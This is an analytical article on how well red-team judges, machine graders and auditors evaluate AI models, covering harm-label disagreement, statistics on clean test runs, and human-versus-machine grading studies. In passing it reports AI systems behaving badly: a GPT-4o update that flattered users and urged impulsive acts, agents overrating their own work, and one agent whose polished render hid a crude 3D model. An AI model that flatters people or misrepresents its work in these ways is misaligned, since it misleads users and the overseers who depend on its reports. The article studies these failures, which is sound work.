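Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what an auditor should find. Nobody has a list of a new model's faults, so a developer who hires red-teamers depends on them to judge whether a particular answer was harmful and whether they searched thoroughly enough that finding nothing means there is little to find. People often disagree about whether an answer was harmful, and the usual ways of estimating what a search missed rest on assumptions that don't hold for red-teaming.

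### Did the attempt succeed?

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to get harmful answers from Anthropic's models of the time. They made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the transcripts on the same scale. Agreement among the four ratings of each transcript, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The paper calls this "poor to fair agreement".

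The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so some disagreement was inevitable. Some workers also asked about explosives or drug synthesis, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell working instructions from nonsense.

Many red-teaming researchers don't define harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Twenty-three gave no definition, and only five developed their own. Most of the others borrowed one from earlier work or relied on their scoring software to determine what counted as harmful.

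Wan and colleagues tested how much the definition matters by running eight automated evaluators from these papers on the same 1,040 answers, half from each of two older models. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful, ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the first model more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that could be chance), and another rated the second more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The researcher who labelled the answers by hand found little difference between the two models.

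All eight evaluators rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10, and they split on the other 112. Here too, the high overall agreement is misleading, because the 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had labelled as harmful. One person assigned those labels by hand, so we can't tell from them which evaluators were right.

Part of the problem is that "success" can mean either that the model did what the attacker asked or that its answer could cause harm. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news complies, but its headline about a pizza-powered Tesla is an obvious joke that nobody is likely to believe. Wan and colleagues counted compliance as success for weapons and hacking, even if the steps wouldn't work, but required plausible harm for fake news. Another team could reasonably do the opposite, and the two teams' success rates would not be comparable.

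Even a clear rule can be hard to apply. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who knows how to program can judge whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

### Harm labels and the people who give them

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collects unusually many opinions on each item. In the part it describes in detail, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers excluded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. They counted a rater as calling a reply unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about matters such as bias and misinformation.

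A safety expert at the company had also labelled each conversation, and five others had verified the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of conversations. The experts called the reply unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%.

If the experts labelled about half of the conversations unsafe, as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's majority missed roughly 60% of the unsafe ones. A developer who let a crowd decide which red-team attempts had succeeded could overlook most of the successes. But the experts also wrote the guidelines for such ratings, so their advantage may have been in applying the company's rules rather than in recognising harm.

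Averages over the whole crowd can hide differences between groups. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user returned. Of the White raters, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black raters. The majority of a five-person panel would call the reply unsafe 25% of the time if the panel were drawn from the White raters, and 84% of the time if it were drawn from the Black raters.

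Homan and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, so the typical gap is probably smaller. They found that race, gender and age affected ratings mostly in combination, and that the effects depended on how harmful the conversation was.

The *PluriHarms* study suggests that background matters less overall, since raters' traits explained only a few percent of the variation in their scores. Li and colleagues found that race and ethnicity didn't significantly predict harm ratings by themselves. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and people who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ones. These raters judged users' prompts rather than AI replies, and most prompts had nothing to do with race. Background may therefore have little effect on most items but a large effect on a few, which will barely show in an average over many subjects. Some apparent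 differences between people may also be inconsistency, because rewording a prompt can change the same person's rating.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and values

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer, without asking raters, why they disagree. They listed what each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each rater, they fitted a simple set of rules that predicted the rater's verdicts from these features. They did the same for the experts' labels and looked for rules that a rater seemed to follow but the experts didn't.

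On the DICES conversations, this turned up three patterns:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply.
- Some thought it unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful subject.

Judging the user instead of the chatbot is a mistake that better instructions might prevent. The other two patterns arise because the guidelines didn't make clear whether the chatbot could change the subject or ask a question. In the researchers' examples of all three patterns, the experts had called the reply safe, so these patterns don't explain the more common disagreement, in which the crowd passed replies that the experts had flagged.

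Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label AI answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public dataset on AI safety. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

They then infer that people would disagree more than the models did, because earlier studies found less disagreement among language models than among people. They suggest that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the whole dataset. No one relabelled anything to test this. The estimate takes the rate at which models disagreed on one group of subjects and applies it to human labels on every subject. The number could be higher, or it could be lower if the other subjects are easier or if several people vote on each label.

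### How researchers choose the judges

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming datasets. Most of them trusted human judgment more than automated scoring, but only eight reported using people to check results. One recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, while others asked students or colleagues.

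Most interviewees who used human evaluators reported no particular criterion for choosing them. One described his evaluators as well-educated, with graduate degrees and good English, but that is little evidence that they could recognise a workable recipe for poison gas. Another said that judging such answers requires professionals, but none of the 22 interviewees had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that the field lacks standards for selecting annotators and designing human evaluation, which makes it hard to compare approaches across studies.

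The interviewees knew that some judgments were beyond them. A foreign researcher struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Two interviewees were unsure whether giving a user the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song should count as a copyright violation.

These interviews can't show how the leading AI companies choose their judges. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Companies may have stricter rules that they don't publish. But public datasets spread their creators' choices, because other researchers often reuse the definitions of harm along with the prompts.

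### What 300 clean tries rule out

Suppose that everyone agrees on what counts as harmful, and that 300 attempts produce no harmful answer. If the model fails with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean record is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

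| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 97% chance of getting through 300 red-team attempts without a failure. If it then answers ten million requests a day, it will fail on about 1,000 of them.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean results are still good evidence about common faults. Suppose a developer thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5% of requests. After 520 attempts with no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to about 44%. Clean results are therefore weakest as evidence about rare faults, which include some of the most dangerous.

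A clean result from a skilled red-teamer can be stronger evidence of safety than the rule of three suggests. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, that one result is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean ordinary attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of exposing an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance of a false alarm about a safe one. A campaign that succeeds against 90% of both would provide no evidence either way. To judge how much a clean result means, the developer therefore needs to know how often the red-teamer succeeds against models known to be unsafe and against models known to be safe, not just an overall success rate. Planted-fault tests can measure both.

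Real campaigns break the assumptions behind the rule in several ways:

- Attempts are rarely independent. About 80% of the attempts in Ganguli and colleagues' data came from some 50 of the roughly 300 workers, and some workers used a template to produce many similar attempts quickly. If 300 attempts are really 30 variations on each of ten ideas, the clean record may be worth little more than ten attempts, which leaves a failure rate of 26% possible.
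- Attempts don't resemble ordinary use. Red-teamers are trying to cause harm, so most users will probably see fewer failures than they do. A determined attacker, however, can keep trying until something works.
- Judges miss some failures. If they recognise only half of the harmful answers, 300 apparently clean attempts leave a failure rate of 2% possible rather than 1%.
- Attempts cover only part of what the model can do. Of the 22 people in the interview study, 19 tested single exchanges, so their clean results say little about longer conversations.

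### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Comparing the findings of two red teams that worked separately can give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are already marked.

Suppose one team finds 40 faults and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The team with 30 has found 12 of the other team's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all the faults, there must be 100:

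total faults ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 remain unseen. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimated total to 97. A rough 95% interval for the total runs from 65 to 129, so the teams could have missed as few as 7 faults or as many as 71.

Estimating the total number of faults from the overlap between two teams' lists assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the teams find faults independently. In practice, red-teamers tend to find the same easy faults. Suppose a model has 20 easy faults and 180 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones. Each team will find about 36 faults, with about 18 on both lists, so the estimated total is 36 × 36 / 18 = 72. Together the teams have found 54 faults, which would leave 18 unseen if the estimate were right. The true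 total is 200, so 146 are unseen.

If the developer assigns one team to cybersecurity and the other to medical advice, the estimate will instead be far too high, because the teams will share few finds even if each has found nearly everything in its own area.

Someone must also decide whether two findings are the same fault. This is harder with a language model than with marked fish, because one weakness can appear in many differently worded answers. If the person comparing the lists recognises only 6 of the 12 shared faults, the estimate doubles to 200.

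Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of capture-recapture on a different problem, where the true total was known. The method used several incomplete logs of AI agents' actions to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them. In one setting, intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so when each action had an exact identifier, but contained it only 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. In another test, the logs were more likely to lose actions that were also harder to see elsewhere. The intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time but were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning.

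The method also can't count faults that neither team had any chance of finding. Ganguli and colleagues tested models that could write some code, but they observed no attempts to get harmful code. They also knew from informal tests inside Anthropic of a successful type of attack that was missing from the workers' data. Two groups of similar workers might have found many of the same faults and produced a reassuringly low estimate, while both missed these areas completely.

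If two red teams with the same brief find few of the same faults, many faults probably remain, but if they find mostly the same ones, an estimate of the total based on that overlap is better read as a minimum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the choice of red-teamers, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results, and finding no risk doesn't imply that the risk is low.

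### People and automated tools

Automated red-teaming can make far more attempts than people can, but it may still leave gaps in coverage. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed results from an online platform with set challenges and found that automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. However, only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled than the rest. The results also cover only known challenges, so they don't show which unknown faults each approach would find.

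*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why such totals are hard to compare. Entrants in open red-teaming competitions range from experts to beginners, so their average results may understate how effective human red-teaming is. Automated tools often make many times more attempts than people, but each attempt may cost much less, so counting attempts until the first success doesn't show which approach is better value.

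In ordinary security testing, people with and without AI can find different weaknesses. For *Beyond Automation* (2026), 40 people in 20 matched pairs looked for weaknesses in software, with one person in each pair using AI. Those with AI found more than twice as many serious weaknesses on average (9.4 against 4.1). They also found 58 weaknesses that the group without AI missed, but missed 16 that the other group found, including ten of high severity and one critical.

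A company that had used only the AI-assisted group would therefore have missed at least 11 serious weaknesses. This doesn't prove that people working without AI notice different kinds of faults, because a second AI-assisted group would also have found some that the first one missed. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare the overlap in findings between these groups with the overlap between two groups working in the same way. The participants were also testing ordinary software, and confirming that a software weakness is real is usually easier than agreeing that a chatbot's answer is harmful.

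### The flattery episode of April 2025

A developer also has to decide what to do when testers are uneasy but can't name a fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case. Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, experienced model designers spent time talking with the new version, as they usually did. They weren't red-teamers in the strict sense, because they were checking how the model behaved in normal use rather than trying to make it cause harm.

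Some of OpenAI's testers said that the updated model "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process. The results of its other tests were generally good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it.

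OpenAI followed the user data and completed the launch on 25 April. The new version flattered people, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

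OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes combined to cause the problem. One was an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. If that explanation is right, the user data was a poor check on the update, because users who enjoy flattery tend to approve of a model that flatters them. The testers could notice something that the company wasn't measuring.

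One case can show that testers' unease is sometimes justified, but not how often. OpenAI wrote about this update because it went wrong. It would have had no reason to publish an explanation if testers had felt uneasy about other updates that turned out well. A vague remark is also easier to interpret once the fault is known.

As with auditors' warnings, most of this unease could be misplaced if bad updates are rare. OpenAI could estimate how often the unease is justified by having testers record before each launch whether they would stop it and why, then comparing their answers with what happened. GPT-4o had only five major updates in its first year, so gathering enough answers from major updates alone would take a long time.

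OpenAI has promised to block launches based on such impressions even when the user data looks good. That policy could have stopped the April update. It will also delay some good updates, and how many depends on how often testers are uneasy about a model with nothing wrong with it.

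## Human and machine evaluators compared on the same material

Machine judges cost far less than specialists, so developers want to know when they can do a specialist's job. In studies that gave both the same material, people were better at judging research ideas and finished professional work. Machine judges have matched or beaten people at finding some definite errors, such as bugs in code. On mathematical proofs, they were too generous in one study and too harsh in another. Most of these studies use human verdicts as the standard, so a machine judge scores lower whenever it is right and the people are wrong.

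### Research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. For each question, four of the researchers scored all three proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

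Researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement with the other pair rose only when a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%.

Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the clearest judgments. They included a pair of proposals in the benchmark if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

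To estimate how well other researchers would do, Baig and colleagues used scores from the two who had not discussed the proposals with the first. They drew one of those scores at random for each proposal and checked which proposal in each pair scored higher. Ignoring ties, the result matched the benchmark's answer 77% of the time. A stricter check, limited to pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

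The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5's lead over the other models may be luck. If 19 models guessed at random and independently, there would be roughly an even chance that the best of them scored 60% or more. The gap between models and researchers is less likely to be luck, but the researchers' 77% measures how often they agreed with the benchmark's answers, which are also one person's opinion. If all the researchers are equally good and make independent mistakes, 77% agreement implies that each is right 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score only 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time.

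The comparison also covers only pairs on which at least one researcher was sure. On typical pairs, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, so their judgments could not serve as a standard for evaluating a model.

Another objection is that neither side had enough time. The schedule allowed researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it, although projects like these take about four months. The models wrote a few thousand tokens (word fragments) at most. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, so it might do better with more time. The models also worked alone, while each researcher had a colleague to point out mistakes. Researchers who conferred briefly were more consistent than a model working alone, but the study didn't test how either would do with a day for each proposal.

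The researchers and the models also seem to err for different reasons. Based on recordings of the discussions, 17% of the researchers' disagreements were attributed to somebody misreading a proposal and 23% to different expectations about what would work. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points when the question was hidden. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure comes from the same runs as its 60% overall, it got only about four of the 18 right. A judge that scores so far below chance is probably applying the wrong criterion consistently, which may be easier to correct than random error.

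### Finished professional work

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index. This benchmark measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, such as animations and architectural drawings, to a standard that a client would accept. The machine judge was an AI agent that opened the files and compared the work with a professional's. Its developers adjusted it until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older models, as people had. They then tried it on two newer ones:

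| Model | Work accepted by people | Work accepted by the machine judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The machine judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made them look two to three times as capable as people thought they were. In one project that shows how this can happen, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, while the 3D model it should have come from was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this, and AI agents still operate such software badly. A judge calibrated on older models may not be reliable on newer ones whose poor work looks better. The Center for AI Safety concludes that human judges are still necessary, and notes that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval also agreed with experts less often than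 the experts agreed with each other.

Models can also judge their own work too leniently. The Remote Labor Index found that AI agents tended to be too optimistic about their work, and that results improved when a separate AI critic reviewed the work and the agent revised it. An agent's own approval is therefore a poor sign that its work is ready to use, and much of that work still falls short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, though some of the shortfall may reflect house style, since Epoch AI set both the tasks and the standard.

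### Mathematical proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared seven machine judges with 48 experts on more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Two experts graded the answers to each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Three of the judges illustrate the range:

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
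|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

The approximate figures follow from the others in the same row. "Flawed" and "sound" mean that the experts failed or passed the proof.

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but it failed more sound proofs and passed more flawed ones than GPT-5.2 Pro did. It passed 88% of the sound proofs (59.4% of all proofs) and 40% of the flawed ones (12.8% of all proofs), for an overall pass rate of 72.2%. This was close to the experts' rate because the flawed proofs it passed offset the sound ones it failed. A developer who chose the judge with the closest pass rate would have picked DeepSeek-V3 over the more accurate GPT-5.2 Pro.

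Gonzalez and colleagues report that experts penalised missing assumptions and false premises, while machine judges often gave partial credit for persuasive structure. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a more restrictive one, so more specific instructions didn't help much. Several machine judges scored too high in combinatorics, but some scored lower than the experts in complex analysis, where mathematicians accept routine steps without a full derivation. A few of the proofs that experts accepted and machine judges failed may contain flaws, since experts also overlook errors.

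*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that a machine judge graded students' proofs too harshly. A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a system built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded each of 30 submissions. The assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, while the machine agreed with the graduates 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last of the question's five parts, the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of answers and with the machine on only 33%.

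When the assistants disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error. When the machine disagreed with an assistant, it had often found a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the assistant did. It also marked students down for leaving out steps that the course allowed them to skip, or for not using the instructor's method. These findings suggest using the machine to point out possible mistakes and leaving the grade to a person, as Mahinpei and colleagues recommend. But the findings don't establish that the machine caught the particular errors the assistants missed.

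The two studies used different judges, which may be why one found leniency and the other harshness. Or machine judges may rely too much on how complete a proof looks. AI-written proofs tend to spell out their steps in formal language, while students leave steps out. Researchers could test this by writing the same flawed argument in both styles and comparing the grades.

Machine judges are better at ranking models than at grading single proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade competition proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models correlated with human experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 solutions into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model,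 o3, matched the experts' grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choices.

The missing reference solutions explain part of the difference, and averaging explains another part. Suppose that a grader's marks are typically off by 2.5 points out of 7, in random directions. Over 30 problems, the average will typically be off by only

2.5 / √30 ≈ 0.46 points

That is small enough to rank models of very different ability, but a single mark is still unreliable. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that consistently go in one direction, such as those of the Remote Labor Index judge. ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. Luong and colleagues recommend using it alongside human graders.

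### Finding definite errors

The case for machine judges is stronger when the job is to find a specific error. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues reported that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Its main weakness was reporting bugs that didn't exist.

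In the more recent sabotage game by Shenoy and colleagues, the best models probably found more planted faults than people did, though the intervals for the difference include zero. Machines don't always do better, since Bowman recognised two saboteurs that Petri's summaries had missed.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with professionals who mark errors in translated text. The best models came close to the professionals on major errors but not on minor ones. The study scored the overlap between two sets of marks from 0 to 1. For major errors, two professionals' marks scored 0.45 and the best models reached 0.43. For minor errors, professionals scored 0.33 and no model exceeded 0.17. Minor errors become more important as translations improve, because good systems make few major ones.

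Neither people nor models were reliable by this measure, and Almaghout and colleagues conclude that both need to improve. In most cases they ran the models with little or no reasoning, so stronger models given more time to reason might do better.

### Why "agrees with humans" is a weak credential

Developers usually justify a machine judge by how well it agrees with people, but that agreement depends on which people they ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated from 1 to 5. One machine judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' average.

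One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random. Flaws in the judge don't explain its weak correlation with the crowd either, since the experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better. When Narayanan compared versions of the judge from the smallest to one 64 times larger, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed close to zero.

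The crowdworkers' scores depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which of 16 systems had summarized it. The experts' scores did depend on the system. The crowd's ratings would therefore be almost useless for choosing between systems, however consistent they were. It isn't known why the groups differed. Both had the same instructions, but the experts rated everything a second time after seeing one another's scores. This raised their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41, which was lower than the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71.

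This result comes from one dataset and one family of older models, and most groups of raters probably differ less. But the same judge can look excellent or worthless depending on whose ratings it is compared with, so a published agreement rate means little without a description of those people.

Even when machine judges are compared with the right people, the judge that agrees with them most may not be the most accurate. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are wrong, and that people approve 15 of those but make no other mistakes. A machine judge that copies every human verdict has 100% agreement but misses the same 15 errors, while a judge that is always right has only 85% agreement. A developer who picks the judge with the higher agreement will choose the one that catches nothing people missed. To avoid this, the developer can test both judges on items with known answers, such as planted faults,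 and compare their hit rates and false alarm rates.

### Whether people and machines make different mistakes

Combining a person with a machine judge helps only if each catches something that the other misses. Suppose that each flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones:

| Reject an answer if | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| one evaluator, working alone, flags it | 70% | 10% |
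| either of two flags it | 91% | 19% |
| both flag it | 49% | 1% |

The last two rows are correct only if the person and the machine make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, all three rows are 70% and 10%, and the money spent on the second evaluator is wasted.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. They evidently recognised some of its false alarms, though they would have missed many of the real bugs without it.

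Other evidence suggests that persuasive presentation can mislead both people and machine judges. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved wrong answers more often after training had made the model's arguments more coherent. The machine judges in QEDBench also gave credit for persuasive structure. This may be because developers train many models on human preferences, and a judge trained this way could learn to favor the qualities that people favor. Both might then accept a fluent proof with a hidden gap.

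People also have to use the machine's suggestions well. Almaghout and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people checking translations marked 1.6 errors per passage with AI suggestions and 0.5 without. They also became more consistent with one another. The suggestions may have helped them find real errors, but both results would also occur if everyone accepted the same suggestions, right or wrong. Testing people on passages with planted errors and passages known to be free of errors could distinguish these explanations.

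A much weaker judge adds little even if its mistakes are independent. Treat the TASTE figures as accuracy for the sake of illustration, with experts right 77% of the time and a model 60%. If one expert and the model disagree, the expert is more likely to be right, so the best policy is always to follow the expert and the model's choice changes nothing. With two experts, the model can break ties:

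0.77² + 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 × 0.60 ≈ 0.81

This is four percentage points better than one expert. A third expert in the same role would bring accuracy to 87%. The model is still worth using if experts are expensive, but only if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes they do.

### What a rejection is worth

Evaluators also have to be compared with the systems they assess. Suppose that an evaluator catches 70% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of right ones. If the system is wrong with probability e, the share of rejections that are justified is

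0.7e / (0.7e + 0.1(1 − e))

For every 1,000 answers:

| System's error rate | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 280 | 60 | 82% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The evaluator is equally skilled in every row, but once the system is wrong less than one time in eight, most of the evaluator's rejections are mistakes. These rates are realistic. GPT-5.2 Pro caught 62% of the flawed proofs in QEDBench and rejected about 9% of the sound ones. About a third of the proofs were flawed, and 77% of its rejections were correct. If only 5% had been flawed, 27% of its rejections would have been correct.

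The evaluator's mistakes also make a system's progress harder to see. The evaluator in the table rejects 13% of answers when the system is wrong 5% of the time and 10.6% when it is wrong 1% of the time, so a fivefold improvement looks small. Even a perfect system appears to fail 10% of the time. A developer who knows the evaluator's error rates can correct for this, but a small error in those rates can change the result substantially. If the false alarm rate is really 8% rather than 10%, the same 13% of rejections implies that the system is wrong 8% of the time, not 5%.

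The effect on training could be worse. At an error rate of 5%, 95 of every 130 rejected answers are correct, so a developer who trains the model to avoid rejected answers will mostly penalise correct ones. If the evaluator tends to reject unfamiliar methods, as ProofAutoGrader sometimes did, the model may learn to avoid those methods even when they work.

The table probably overstates how reliable evaluators of very good systems are, because it holds their skill constant. A better system makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining mistakes are harder to find. If the hit rate falls from 70% to 40% at an error rate of 5%, only 17% of rejections are justified.

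The evaluator can still be useful. At an error rate of 5%, it approves 870 of the 1,000 answers, and only 15 of those are wrong, so the error rate among approved answers falls to 1.7%. It rejects 35 wrong answers but also 95 right ones. Discarding every rejected answer is therefore worthwhile if letting a wrong answer through does more than 2.7 times as much harm as losing a right one (95/35). That is clearly true for drug doses but probably not for restaurant recommendations. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold rises to about 14 times.

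Checking the rejected answers again is usually better than discarding them. If a second evaluator with the same error rates and independent mistakes also rejects an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 27% to 72%. But both evaluators reject only 49% of wrong answers, and if they share mistakes, the second rejection raises that chance by less.

These calculations assume that a rejection comes without evidence. If an evaluator points to the line where a proof fails, or supplies an input that crashes a program, others can check the rejection without trusting the evaluator. A developer who doesn't have time to review every rejection could start with the ones that include such evidence.

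## Whether credentials justify deference

When an evaluator rejects a model and gives evidence, other people can check the verdict, but they can't check an approval, because no single finding proves a model safe. A regulator or customer who reads "no serious problems found" has to decide whether to defer to the evaluator, which means accepting the verdict because of who gave it.

People usually decide whether to defer to an evaluator based on credentials, such as degrees, years of experience, a licence or a reputation for independence. Credentials describe what an evaluator brings to the job, while hit rates and false alarm rates on known cases measure how well the evaluator does it. Rules about who may evaluate AI could require both, but the main ones in late 2026 deal almost entirely with credentials.

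### Who may judge a frontier model

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from those responsible for all three.

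The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to wording quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, because a filter can block everything its designers intended and still miss a new way of asking for a weapon. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader. In December the companies set 31 December as the deadline for hiring auditors. Stan reports that they also aim to have board committees review compliance by 31 January.

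The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points this out and calls for minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality checks. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules on who can audit. But she is right that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

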